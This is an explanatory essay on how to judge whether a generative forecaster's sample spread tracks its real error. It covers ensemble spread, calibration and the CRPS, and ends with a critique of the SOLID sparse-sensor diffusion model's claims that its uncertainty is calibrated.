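# Does a generative forecaster's predicted uncertainty track its actual error? Checks with the continuous ranked probability score and distance from observations

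## What does the spread of a generative forecaster's samples mean?

A generative forecaster is a model that draws random samples of an outcome given its inputs, whereas an ordinary model gives one best guess. Running it fifty times on this morning's weather produces fifty versions of tomorrow's. People treat the forecast as more certain where the versions agree and less certain where they differ. Weather services have run sets of forecasts like this since 1992, when the American and European centres started the first global systems. Those systems run a physical simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions. Neural networks now produce the same kind of output with far less computation, and researchers apply them to air pollution, ocean chemistry and fluid flow as well as weather.

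People often cite two findings as evidence that the spread of a generative forecaster's samples can be trusted. Forecasts with wider spread do worse on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which penalizes a whole predicted distribution based on the single value that occurred, and the spread grows with distance from the sensors. Judging either finding requires knowing what the spread is and what would make it accurate or inaccurate.

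### From noise to an ensemble

Many generative forecasters are diffusion models, the family behind most image generators. Training takes real outcomes, adds random noise to them in varying amounts, and adjusts a neural network until it can estimate the noise and so remove it. To make a forecast, one starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, each pass clearing away some of the noise, until a plausible outcome remains. The network receives the inputs at every pass, and this, as Li, Carver and colleagues (2023), in *SEEDS*, explain, is what turns a generator of weather in general into a generator of weather that fits those inputs. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, built a global weather model of this kind at Google DeepMind. Its inputs are the two latest states of the atmosphere, twelve hours apart, and its output is the state twelve hours later, which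 then serves as an input to the next step; thirty steps make a fifteen-day forecast. Start again with the same two states and different noise, and a different fortnight comes out. (In the published tests the members also began from slightly different versions of the current weather, to reflect doubt about the inputs.)

The samples for one forecast case form an ensemble, and each sample is a member. At any one place and time, K members x₁ … x_K have

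mean m = (x₁ + … + x_K) / K

spread s = √[ ((x₁ − m)² + … + (x_K − m)²) / (K − 1) ]

Suppose five members forecast noon temperatures of 14, 15, 15, 16 and 20°C for tomorrow. The mean is 16, the squared differences from it add up to 22, and the spread is √(22/4), or about 2.3 degrees. Repeating this at every point of a grid gives a map of the spread. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Spatiotemporal Field Diffusion with Sparse Supervision* (Valencia, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes such maps from 100 samples under fixed inputs. The European weather centre ECMWF uses 50 members plus an unperturbed control run, according to its *Ensemble mean and spread*. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Ensemble spread* instead defines the term as the average difference from the mean, which for the five members would be 1.6 degrees if one ignores the signs. It adds that people often use the spread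 to predict the size of the forecast error.

Reducing an ensemble to a mean and a spread loses much of its information. In GenCast's forecasts of Typhoon Hagibis, which reached Japan in 2019, the individual members were sharp, realistic weather maps even fifteen days ahead, but their mean was blurred. ECMWF's *ENS Mean and Spread*, a guide for forecasters, warns that the mean may match none of the possible states. It also notes that two similar-looking charts can have very different values at the same location if a steep gradient is in a slightly different position in each. A large spread may therefore reflect uncertainty about where a front is, even when there is little doubt that it exists.

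The standard deviation also doesn't show how many members are needed to describe unlikely outcomes. Li and colleagues estimate that it takes 10,000 members to find the probability of a 1% event to within 10% of its value. On average, 100 of those members would show the event, and a count of that size varies by chance by about 10, or 10%.

The same inputs can lead to different outcomes for two kinds of reason. One is that inputs are missing or noisy, so more than one true state of the atmosphere fits them. The resulting uncertainty is usually called aleatoric, which *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) defines as randomness that is irreducible from the perspective of a model. How much is irreducible depends on the model, since a richer one that tracks more of the hidden variables can resolve some of what a simpler one treats as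 noise (*Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, 2026).

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model itself, and it comes from finite training data and an imperfect learning algorithm. Alet and colleagues represent it by training four separate networks and taking a quarter of the ensemble members from each. Fresh noise in a single network would not represent it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the most-cited definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that enough data would remove, by giving a case where no amount of data from the place of use can resolve the uncertainty but one sample from elsewhere can.

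### Uncertainty and realised error

Suppose the temperature turns out to be 13°C. The ensemble mean was 16°C, so the actual error is 3°C, while the spread was 2.3°C. Was the spread too small?

Nobody can tell from this one case. Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, describe a forecast's uncertainty as a distribution of errors, from which the error that occurs is one random draw. A draw of 3 would be unremarkable whether the standard deviation were 2, 2.3 or 4, and tomorrow happens only once, so there is no second draw. Talagrand, Candille and Descamps (2009), in *On Some Aspects of Ensemble Prediction*, argue that the probability distribution an ensemble is meant to sample has no objective existence, and that nobody knows it any better after the event than before. They conclude that only statistics over many forecasts can validate an ensemble.

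A single miss can be strong evidence against a forecaster if it is extreme. If a forecaster issues a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the chance of the temperature falling 6 degrees or more from its centre should be about two in a billion, so it is reasonable to blame the forecaster after one such miss. An ordinary miss does not justify that conclusion. According to ECMWF's guide, a low spread implies a low error on average, but any individual forecast may still be good or bad by chance.

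As a remedy, Grimit and Mass describe pooling cases that have something in common. For example, across several hundred days on which the spread was close to 2 degrees, the typical size of the errors should also be close to 2 degrees. One can repeat this check for days with a spread of 3, 4 and so on. However, each group gives only an average error distribution for its members, so a group can look right even if half of its forecasts were too wide and half too narrow.

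Finer grouping would help, but it soon leaves too few cases in each group. Talagrand and colleagues give the example of forecasting a pressure pattern over the North Atlantic at 165 grid points, with only five ensemble members and two thresholds at each point. Each point then has 21 possible forecasts, so the whole map has around 10²¹⁸, while three winters provide about 450 cases. In practice, everyone checks one place and one variable at a time and pools many cases together.

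### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so 90% intervals should contain the truth 90% of the time. Sharpness is how narrow the predicted distributions are. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) note that calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes, while sharpness depends only on the forecasts. They recommend that a forecaster be as sharp as possible subject to being calibrated.

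Calibration by itself is not enough. For example, a town might have two equally common kinds of day, settled and unsettled. The noon temperature is normally distributed around 10°C on both, with a standard deviation of 1°C on settled days and 3°C on unsettled days. An ideal forecaster, who can tell the two kinds apart from the morning's weather map, gives a 90% interval of 10 ± 1.6°C on settled days and 10 ± 4.9°C on unsettled days, which is 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean.

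Another forecaster never looks at the map. Every day it issues the town's long-run distribution, an even mixture of the settled-day and unsettled-day distributions, whose 90% interval is 10 ± 3.85. This interval contains practically every settled day and 80% of the unsettled ones, which makes 90% overall. Its intervals at other probability levels also have the right coverage, because over the years the temperatures follow the long-run distribution. So this forecaster is calibrated, but it cannot tell an easy day from a hard one. Talagrand and colleagues call such a system reliable (their word for calibrated) and "totally useless". It is less sharp than the ideal forecaster, with 90% intervals 7.7 degrees wide against an average of 6.6. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) attributes the whole difference between two such forecasters to the information they use.

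Gneiting and colleagues simulated a similar contest over 10,000 cases, but they moved the centre of the true distribution from case to case and kept its width fixed. For each case, they recorded the probability that the forecast had given to values at or below the one that occurred. For a calibrated forecaster, these probabilities should spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram should be flat. (A rank histogram applies the same idea to an ensemble by counting how many members fall below the truth.) The histograms were flat for both the ideal forecaster and the long-run forecaster.

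A more worrying competitor comes from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill. Each time, it randomly picks a forecast centred half a unit too high, one centred half a unit too low, or one with the right centre but a standard deviation 30% too large. Every forecast it issues is wrong, but its histogram looks flat because the faults offset one another when the forecasts are pooled. The predicted and actual cumulative probabilities differ by at most 0.0032.

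### Three claims about the spread

When people praise a forecaster's uncertainty, they may mean that the spread has the right average size, that it is larger when the errors are larger, or that the model can detect its own mistakes. A forecaster can have one of these properties without another, even in the town with two sorts of day. The table adds a forecaster who reads the map correctly but always reports half the ideal spread. The spread–error ratio in the last column is the root-mean-square spread divided by the root-mean-square error of the forecast mean. That error is √((1² + 3²)/2), or 2.24 degrees, for all three forecasters, because they all centre their forecasts on 10.

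| Forecaster | Spread on settled / unsettled days | Share of days inside the 90% interval, settled / unsettled | Spread–error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 / 3 | 90% / 90% | 1 |
| Long-run distribution | 2.24 / 2.24 | nearly 100% / 80% | 1 |
| Half the ideal spread | 0.5 / 1.5 | 59% / 59% | 0.5 |

A ratio of 1 shows that the spread is the right size on average, but not that it is right in individual cases, as the example of the long-run forecaster shows. *Multi-model ocean oxygen fields predicted by conditional diffusion models* (2026) tests a diffusion model that learns from the output of several climate models, leaving out each climate model in turn. The raw ensembles were far too narrow, and a correction with a median factor of about 12 brought the average ratio to 1.0. For individual climate models, the ratio still ranged from 0.2, where the error was five times the spread, to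 2.7. The paper warns against reading the corrected spread as the uncertainty for any one climate model.

A forecaster's samples can spread more where its errors are larger even when the size of the spread is wrong. In *Uncertainty-Aware Spatiotemporal Super-Resolution Data Assimilation with Diffusion Models*, Ayapilla, Miyashita and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a simulated ocean jet from a coarse forecast and sparse observations, rerunning their sampler with new noise while keeping the inputs fixed. The spread and the errors were both largest in the active regions with steep gradients. Yet the spread–error ratio stayed well below 1 for most of the run, and the 90% intervals contained the truth much less than 90% of the time. (They advise some caution about the absolute levels, because the reference came from a finer simulation.) Drawing more members did not fix this. Coverage rose at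 first but barely changed beyond about 30 members, as one would expect, because extra members describe the model's distribution better without changing it.

Both popular checks look for this match between spread and error. The CRPS check uses a score, and the distance check works indirectly, by assuming that errors grow away from the sensors. The result is often called "calibrated" anyway. Valencia and colleagues, for example, use the word for uncertainty maps whose correlation with the error exceeds 0.7. But the spread of the forecaster with half the ideal spread has exactly the same correlation with the error as the ideal one's, and its 90% intervals miss the true value on four days in ten.

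The claim that a model recognises its own mistakes is much stronger than the claim that it is calibrated on average, but loose wording can imply it. Price and colleagues write that a well-calibrated forecast "should know when it may be wrong", and then test GenCast with two tools that, by their own description, evaluate calibration on average. The phrase is fine if it means only that the spread should be wider on unsettled days. Taken literally, it requires a forecaster to recognise which of its forecasts will be wrong, which even the ideal forecaster can't do. On about three settled days in a thousand, the town's temperature is more than 3 degrees away from 10. The ideal forecaster's spread on those days is still 1 degree, because nothing on the morning's map distinguishes them from other settled days. A forecaster that has learned the wrong distribution does even worse, because it draws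 all its members from that distribution, and they can agree closely with one another while all being far from the truth.

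## How does the CRPS grade a set of samples?

Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, but the CRPS gives each forecast its own number as soon as the outcome arrives. It compares the two at every threshold. A forecast of tomorrow's noon temperature implies some probability that it will be at most 10°C, a higher one that it will be at most 11°C, and so on. The curve of these probabilities is the cumulative distribution F, where F(x) is the predicted probability of a value no greater than x. The outcome y has a curve of the same kind, a step that is 0 at every threshold below y and 1 from y upwards. Squaring the gap between the two curves and integrating over all thresholds gives the score:

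CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

where 1{x ≥ y} is the step. At a single threshold the squared gap is the Brier score, a common penalty for yes-or-no forecasts such as the chance of rain.

For an ensemble of K members, F is a staircase that climbs by 1/K at each member. Suppose a forecaster draws the samples 1, 2 and 4, and the observation is 3. The two curves differ only between 1 and 4:

| Stretch | Predicted F | Step at 3 | Squared gap × width |
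|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 |
| 2 to 3 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/9 |
| 3 to 4 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/9 |

The total is 6/9, or 0.667.

A second form of the score needs no curves. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, whose journal version of 2007 is the usual reference, write it as

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast and E is the average over such draws. In words, it is the mean distance from the samples to the observation, minus half the mean distance between samples. In the example, the distances to the observation are 2, 1 and 1, with a mean of 4/3. There are nine ways to pick one sample and then another (the same one may come up twice), and their distances add up to 12, so the mean is again 4/3 and half of it is 2/3. The score is 4/3 − 2/3 = 0.667, as before.

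Without the subtraction, a forecaster would score best by putting every sample on the median and showing no uncertainty. Both forms give a result in the units of the outcome, here degrees, and both reduce to the absolute error when the forecast is a single value. Gneiting and Raftery put a minus sign in front so that higher is better, but most users drop it. The score covers one place and one variable at a time, so it doesn't measure whether the values at neighbouring places are consistent with each other.

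### Correcting for a small ensemble

The score of 0.667 is exact for a forecast that consists of only those three values. But a generative forecaster could have drawn thousands of samples, and we usually want to score the distribution they come from. The calculation that gave 0.667 overestimates that score on average, because three of the nine pairs match a sample with itself, at a distance of zero, whereas two independent draws from a continuous distribution practically never coincide. The fair estimator therefore averages over only the six pairs of different samples. Their mean distance is 12/6 = 2, half of that is 1, and the score falls to 4/3 − 1 = 0.333.

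The two answers differ this much because the ensemble is tiny. On average, the plain estimate exceeds the score of the underlying distribution by E|X − X′|/(2K). For a calibrated normal forecaster, this excess is a third of that score with three members and 2% with fifty.

Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, points out that the excess grows with the width of the forecast, so overconfident ensembles get plain scores that are too good. If the outcomes are normally distributed and the forecaster draws three independent members around the right centre, the plain score is best when the spread is only 0.53 times the correct one. With fifty members, the best spread is 0.96 times the correct one.

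*AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024), which describes an ECMWF weather network trained to minimize a version of this score directly, rearranges the fair estimator into an average over pairs of members. Each pair contributes the distance from the observation to the interval between the two members, which is zero if the observation lies inside. In the example, 3 lies one unit outside the interval from 1 to 2 and inside the other two intervals, so the score is 1/3.

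The fair score has a flaw. If every member but one matches the observation exactly, each pair contains a match, so the score is zero however far off the last member is. Exact matches become more likely when numbers are stored at low precision, as they often are in training. Lang and colleagues therefore train on a blend of 95% fair score and 5% plain score, which they call "almost fair".

The correction is valid only if the members are independent draws from one distribution. Samples from a single network with fresh noise and fixed inputs meet this condition, but many working ensembles don't quite. Price and colleagues report the plain score for GenCast because its members have to reuse a limited set of starting states from a physics-based ensemble, which the fair score would not model correctly. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) also reports the plain score, because its members come from several training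 seeds, and notes that the choice makes little difference at around fifty members. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) prefers the fair score so that ensemble size does not affect the average score. Its formula omits the factor of ½, which is correct only if the sum counts each pair once.

Roberts analyzes correction steps that make the members depend on one another, such as stretching each member's distance from the ensemble mean. According to Roberts's formulas, choosing the stretch that minimizes the fair score makes an already reliable nine-member ensemble about a quarter wider than it should be, even though its score improves.

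### Why honest reporting is the best policy

A score is proper if a forecaster who believes that the outcome follows some distribution G cannot expect a better score by issuing anything other than G. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, and one threshold is enough to see why. Let p be the true probability that the temperature is at most 12°C, and let q be the probability in the forecast. The expected penalty at that threshold is

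p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Nothing the forecaster does can change p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only if q equals p. Integrating over all thresholds gives

expected CRPS = ∫ G(1 − G) dx + ∫ (F − G)² dx

so the expected score is a part that comes from the unpredictability of the outcome plus a part that comes from issuing the wrong distribution.

A score can seem to encourage both accuracy and sharpness and still fail this test. One of Gneiting and Raftery's examples adds the squared error of the forecast mean to the variance of the forecast. If the true standard deviation is σ and the forecaster reports s, this score averages σ² + s². The average is lowest at s = 0, so a forecaster does best by reporting no uncertainty, whatever the value of σ.

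Propriety concerns the expected score only. On any one day, a forecaster who is too narrow and lucky will beat an honest one.

### Scores for a normal forecast

If the forecast is normal with standard deviation σ, and the observation lies z standard deviations from its centre, the integral has a closed form:

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

Here φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal.

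| Error | CRPS |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.234σ |
| 1σ | 0.602σ |
| 2σ | 1.453σ |
| 3σ | 2.437σ |

The score rises with the spread by construction. Even a perfect hit scores 0.234σ, because the forecast also gave probability to values that did not occur. In the town where the ideal forecaster's spread is 1 degree on settled days and 3 degrees on unsettled days, a perfect hit on an unsettled day scores 0.70, which is worse than the 0.60 for a one-degree miss on a settled day.

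When the observation is more than about two standard deviations from the centre of a normal forecast, the CRPS is almost exactly the absolute error minus 0.564σ. It therefore grows linearly with the error, unlike the logarithmic score, as Gneiting notes in a set of lecture slides. The logarithmic score depends on the probability density at the observed value and, for a normal forecast, grows with the square of the error. The CRPS thus penalizes overconfidence only mildly. Suppose the temperature ends up 6 degrees from the centre of the forecast. A forecaster with a spread of 1 degree gave an error at least this large a probability of about two in a billion, and scores 5.4. One with a spread of 3 degrees gave it a probability of about 5%, and scores 4.4.

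The average score of a calibrated normal forecaster follows from the second form of the CRPS. The observation is then just another draw from the forecast distribution, so its mean distance from a sample is the same as the mean distance between two samples. The difference between two independent draws is normal with standard deviation √2σ, and its absolute value averages 2σ/√π. Hence

expected CRPS = 2σ/√π − ½ · 2σ/√π = σ/√π ≈ 0.564σ

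The ideal forecaster in the town therefore averages a CRPS of 0.56 on settled days and 1.69 on unsettled days, though it is equally good on both. Gneiting and Raftery warn that anyone comparing scores from different sets of situations can mistake a difference in difficulty for a difference in forecast quality.

### Comparing an ensemble with a single forecast

The CRPS of a single value is its absolute error, so researchers often put an ensemble's CRPS and a single-valued model's absolute error in the same table. Gneiting and Raftery recommend the CRPS as "a direct way of comparing deterministic and probabilistic forecasts". Valencia and colleagues also rely on this equivalence with absolute error.

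If one model issues a calibrated normal ensemble and another issues only that ensemble's mean, their forecasts have the same centre and are equally accurate in that sense. But the ensemble's CRPS averages σ/√π, or 0.564σ, while the absolute error of the mean averages σ√(2/π), or 0.798σ. The ensemble therefore appears 29% better.

A model that issues one random sample does even worse, with an average absolute error of 2σ/√π, or 1.128σ, twice the CRPS of the full ensemble. The fair formula divides by zero when there is only one member, and *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) drops the formula's second term in that case, which leaves the absolute error. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) notes that a single-valued neural network estimates the mean of the possible outcomes,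 while ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast is a single run of a simulation. Their absolute errors therefore aren't directly comparable.

I don't think the comparison is always wrong.

Comparing the CRPS of a probabilistic forecast with that of a single-valued one is a fair way to judge how good each forecast is as issued, since a single value makes no allowance for error. The comparison is misleading as evidence that one model has learned more about the outcome. *Bayesian inference of quasi-linear radial diffusion parameters using Van Allen Probes* (2020) compares two versions of a model of the Earth's radiation belts and concludes that the probabilistic treatment improves the solver's performance. The probabilistic version has a mean CRPS of 0.429, which is 14% lower than the single-valued version's 0.499. If the errors were normal, adding a calibrated spread around the single-valued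 forecasts would have reduced their CRPS by 29% without changing their centres.

One remedy is to compare the absolute error of the ensemble's median or mean with that of the single-valued model. Another is to turn the single values into distributions first. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) does this for both AI and physical models. It finds the distributions with the lowest average CRPS on the test data, under the constraint that a higher model output never leads to a lower distribution. By this measure, the neural network GraphCast outperformed ECMWF's high-resolution physical model. The physical model's converted score was also very close to the average CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble, which suggests that the converted distributions are a reasonable substitute for a real ensemble. *Towards Fair Comparisons of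 AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applies the same conversion with a version of the CRPS that gives more weight to extreme values.

### Splitting the average into reliability and resolution

An average CRPS mixes the difficulty of the cases with the quality of the forecasts. In 2000 Hersbach showed how to split an ensemble's average score into a reliability part, closely connected to the rank histogram, and a remainder that depends on the average spread and on the outliers. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, set out the general recipe:

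average CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the average score from issuing the long-run distribution of outcomes every time. The other two parts use a calibrated version of each forecast, which is the distribution of the outcomes that followed when the forecaster issued that forecast. Miscalibration, formerly called reliability, is how much the average score improves when the calibrated versions replace the original forecasts. Discrimination, or resolution, is how much better the calibrated versions score on average than the long-run distribution.

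The town's three forecasters show how the parts combine. These values follow from the normal distributions already assumed:

| Forecaster | Average CRPS | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.128 | 0 | 0.067 | 1.195 |
| Long-run distribution | 1.195 | 0 | 0 | 1.195 |
| Half the ideal spread | 1.220 | 0.092 | 0.067 | 1.195 |

The split is easy to calculate here because the town has only two kinds of forecast, and each recurs on half of all days. Real ensembles almost never repeat. If every forecast is different, each group contains one case, the "calibrated version" is the value that occurred, and the whole score counts as miscalibration. Every practical method has to work around this problem, and the resulting split depends on the method.

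Arnold and colleagues use several methods to measure the miscalibration of one-day-ahead ensemble forecasts of rainfall at Frankfurt Airport. The forecasts have an average CRPS of 0.75 and an uncertainty of 1.21. A slightly modified version of Hersbach's method gives a miscalibration of 0.08. Splitting the Brier score at each threshold and adding the results gives 0.16, and doing the same with quantiles gives 0.18. Their own method, which assumes that outcomes tend to be higher when the forecast distribution is higher, gives 0.34. They also show that the resolution part of Hersbach's method can be negative, which makes no sense for a measure of how well forecasts tell cases apart.

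Their method has its own problem when the spread varies. It can rank two forecasts only if one distribution lies entirely above the other, and two normal distributions with different standard deviations always cross. Arnold and colleagues cut off the far tails to remove crossings there, but that would not help with the town's two forecasts, which cross in the middle, at 10°C.

The CRPS of two pooled samples is the weighted average of their separate scores, but Leutbecher (2016) notes in *Ensemble Verification II* that this is not true of Hersbach's components. Overall reliability therefore cannot be computed by averaging the reliability of separate regions.

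### Why a low average score does not establish calibration

The forecaster with half the ideal spread has 90% intervals that contain the truth only 59% of the time, yet its average CRPS is just 8% worse than the ideal one's. More generally, if a normal forecast has the right centre and a spread of s, while the true standard deviation is σ, then

expected CRPS = [ √(2(s² + σ²)) − s ] / √π

At s = σ, the expected CRPS is 0.564σ. Halving the spread raises it to 0.610σ, and doubling the spread raises it to 0.656σ. The curve is flat near its minimum, so a moderate error in the spread raises the score only slightly.

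A modest gain in accuracy can outweigh that penalty. Suppose a fourth forecaster in the town has extra instruments that reduce the standard deviation of its errors by 10%, to 0.9 degrees on settled days and 2.7 on unsettled ones, but it reports half of those values as its spread. Its average CRPS is 1.098, which beats the ideal map-reader's 1.128, even though its 90% intervals miss on four days in ten. This is consistent with propriety, which only guarantees that the fourth forecaster would score even better on average if it reported its actual uncertainty.

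When a forecast is biased, the spread that gives the best CRPS can be too large. Leutbecher and Haiden, in *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*, approximate the CRPS from the variance of the ensemble mean's error, the spread–error ratio and the bias. They warn that developers who tune a biased system on CRPS alone will end up with too much spread. For a normal forecast whose bias equals the standard deviation of its errors, the best-scoring spread is about 1.48 times that standard deviation, so the forecast is over-dispersed if a user then removes the bias.

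Leutbecher and Haiden also analyzed why the CRPS for temperatures high above the tropics got several percent worse between two versions of ECMWF's model. Using their approximation, they attributed 86% of the change to the bias, which had shifted by less than a tenth of a degree, and 14% to the error variance. Changes in the spread accounted for less than 0.1%.

Conversely, calibration can change a great deal while accuracy barely changes. In *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, Wessel and Allen (2026) adjusted day-ahead electricity price forecasts to make the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies within chosen price ranges. Calibration for negative prices improved substantially, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

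Some researchers still use the CRPS to measure calibration. *OpenEstimate* (2025), a benchmark that asks language models to estimate real-world quantities, defines calibration correctly but measures it with a CRPS ratio. A model could improve that ratio just by making better central guesses. Detecting a spread that is half the right size requires counting how often the intervals contain the true value or comparing the spread with the errors.

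## What did the sparse-sensor model SOLID report about its own uncertainty?

Valencia and colleagues offer both popular checks as evidence that the uncertainty of their model, SOLID, is calibrated. They don't report the coverage of its intervals or its spread–error ratio. SOLID (short for "sparse-only field diffusion") turns readings from scattered sensors into a map of the whole area, either at the time of the readings or one time step later.

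### Training without complete maps

Diffusion models of weather and fluids usually learn from complete maps, which real sensors never supply. SOLID learns from the sensor readings alone. At each denoising step, its network receives three grids of the same size: the partly denoised map, the sensor readings with zeros where there is no sensor, and a mask with a 1 at each sensor and a 0 elsewhere. The mask allows the network to distinguish a reading of zero from a missing one.

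During training, the network estimates the noise in the map, and the loss counts its mistakes only at the targets, which are the places with an observed value at the time of the forecast:

loss = Σ M(p) · (ε(p) − ε̂(p))² / Σ M(p)

Here p runs over the grid points, ε is the noise, ε̂ is the network's estimate of it, and M is 1 at targets and 0 elsewhere, so errors outside the targets do not add to the loss.

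During SOLID's training, errors count 5 to 10% more at places that are both sensors and targets. Valencia and colleagues justify this extra weight partly by their finding that uncertainty rises with distance from the sensors. The training therefore slightly favours that pattern, though the weight has no effect when sensors and targets do not overlap, as in their tests of sensor density.

In *Incomplete Data, Complete Dynamics*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an earlier diffusion model on incomplete data. They proved that, with a loss of this kind, if a place has no chance of being a target for a given set of inputs, the best network's output there is arbitrary because no training signal reaches it. They therefore choose inputs and targets so that every place outside the inputs is sometimes a target. SOLID's training meets this condition when the sensor layout changes at random from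 case to case, but not when one layout is used for the whole dataset. In that case, a network that applies the same filters across the grid will probably still produce plausible values in the gaps, but no observations there will have determined those values or their spread.

### A simulated fluid and Delhi's buses

Valencia and colleagues tested SOLID on two datasets. One simulates a two-dimensional fluid stirred by a steady force on a 64×64 grid. Each map shows the vorticity, or how fast the fluid is spinning at each point. The simulation gives the true value everywhere, so the researchers could hide most of the values from the model and still check its predictions at any point. The paper's main text describes 1,000 simulated runs and 100,000 training steps, but the appendix describes 100,000 runs and 600,000 steps.

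The stated sensor densities count inputs and targets together. The default density of 10% selects about 409 of the 4,096 grid points. SOLID receives the values at half of these points and the other half are its targets, so its input covers about 5% of the grid.

The other dataset comes from *AIRDELHI*, for which Chauhan, Ranu and colleagues mounted low-cost sensors in the drivers' cabins of 13 public buses in Delhi for 91 days from November 2020. The sensors measured PM2.5, the mass of particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres in each cubic metre of air. The readings averaged 208 micrograms, with a standard deviation of 114. For forecasting, researchers average the readings over one-kilometre squares and half-hour periods, and SOLID's map of the city is 21 squares by 20. No complete map of the pollution exists, so researchers can check a forecast only where a bus was.

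### The effect of the sensors on the score

In one test on the fluid, SOLID's average CRPS was 0.025 at locations where it had received sensor readings, 0.066 at targets without a sensor, and 0.069 over the full grid. Filling the gaps by interpolation before applying the model gave worse scores, at best 0.081 at locations with readings and 0.139 at targets without a sensor.

The CRPS was thus 2.6 times as high away from the sensors. A calibrated forecaster's CRPS would rise this much if the outcome were 2.6 times as uncertain there. A model with no spread could show the same rise, because its CRPS equals its absolute error, which also grows away from the sensors.

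Valencia and colleagues do not give the sensor density for this test. The test evidently differs from their main comparison, where SOLID scored 0.384 at the default density and 0.097 even at 40%. The task may have been to reconstruct the present map, which should be easier than forecasting the next one.

They varied the density and the pattern of the sensors in a separate experiment. The sensors were either scattered at random or packed into blocks of 8×8 points, and the layout was either the same for every case or different for each. The average CRPS was:

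| Inputs and targets, share of grid | One layout for all cases | Own layout for each case |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered, 4% | 1.37 | 1.23 |
| Scattered, 10% | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Scattered, 40% | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 2 blocks, 3% | 1.37 | 2.06 |
| 6 blocks, 9% | 2.04 | 1.84 |
| 26 blocks, 41% | 0.97 | 0.95 |

(The scattered scores in the last column match those of a model trained on a tenth of the data, which is why the default density gives 0.48 here and 0.384 in the main comparison.)

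SOLID's continuous ranked probability score improved twelvefold when the share of points observed rose from 4% to 40%, with the points scattered differently in each case. At around 10%, grouping the same number of points into blocks made the score about four times worse.

Distance probably explains much of that difference. Each grid point has 80 others within five grid spacings, so if each point has a 5% chance of being an input, the chance that none of those 80 is a sensor is 0.95⁸⁰, or under 2%. The average distance to the nearest sensor is a little over two spacings. With three blocks of inputs, large parts of the grid are much further from the nearest input.

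In the table, the fixed layout's score worsened from 1.37 with two blocks to 2.04 with six, which looks like luck. A fixed layout is a single random draw, so its score depends on how close the target blocks happened to be to the input blocks. Valencia and colleagues suggest that the fixed layout did better than the varying one with two blocks because it guarantees that some region is always observed. But that guarantee would also hold with six blocks, where the fixed layout did worse.

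### Comparisons with other models

SOLID had the best score in most of the comparisons on the fluid. However, at 4% density with the full training data, the diffusion model DDO did better, scoring 1.10 to SOLID's 1.21.

Five of the nine rival models give a single value, so their CRPS is their absolute error. Adding a calibrated normal spread, without making the forecasts more accurate, would lower that score by 29%. At 40% density, SOLID's CRPS was 79% lower than the best score among these five, so SOLID must have learned more about the flow. At 4% density, it was 25% lower, which the spread alone could explain.

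SOLID scored 25.7 on the Delhi data, ahead of SCENT, the best of its nine rivals, at 28.5. SCENT also gives a single value, and its developers include three of SOLID's four authors. Park, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SCENT*, had already found that another model, AROMA, was more accurate on the same benchmark, with a root-mean-square error of 40.8 against SCENT's 44.2. Valencia and colleagues did not include AROMA in their comparison.

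The 10% advantage over SCENT is surprisingly small for a calibrated ensemble. If the forecast distributions are normal and calibrated, the average absolute error of the ensemble mean is √2 times the average CRPS, even if the spread varies from case to case. A CRPS of 25.7 would imply an absolute error of 36.4, much worse than SCENT's 28.5. If SOLID's mean were as accurate as SCENT's forecasts, a calibrated normal spread would give it a CRPS of 20.1. With that accuracy, a CRPS of 25.7 would require the spread to be either about 0.15 or about 2.4 times the correct size in every case.

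So either SOLID's central forecasts were less accurate than SCENT's, or its spread was too wide or too narrow, or the distributions were far from normal. The absolute error of SOLID's ensemble mean would help distinguish these explanations, but Valencia and colleagues do not report it for Delhi.

### From 100 samples to a claim of calibration

SOLID's uncertainty maps show the standard deviation of 100 samples at each grid point. For forecasts several steps ahead, Valencia and colleagues ran 100 separate sequences, feeding each sequence's own predictions at the sensor locations back into the model as if they were new readings.

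The SOLID paper reports that "per-sample" uncertainty has a strong positive correlation with CRPS, and that uncertainty rises with distance to the nearest observed location. A two-panel figure shows both relationships. The paper also cites the figure for a correlation above 0.7 between the uncertainty maps and the prediction error, and concludes that SOLID's uncertainties are "well calibrated".

Maps provide other evidence. In the fluid, uncertainty was high mostly where errors were large, and both grew as the forecast went further ahead. In Delhi, uncertainty was high in the gaps between the buses.

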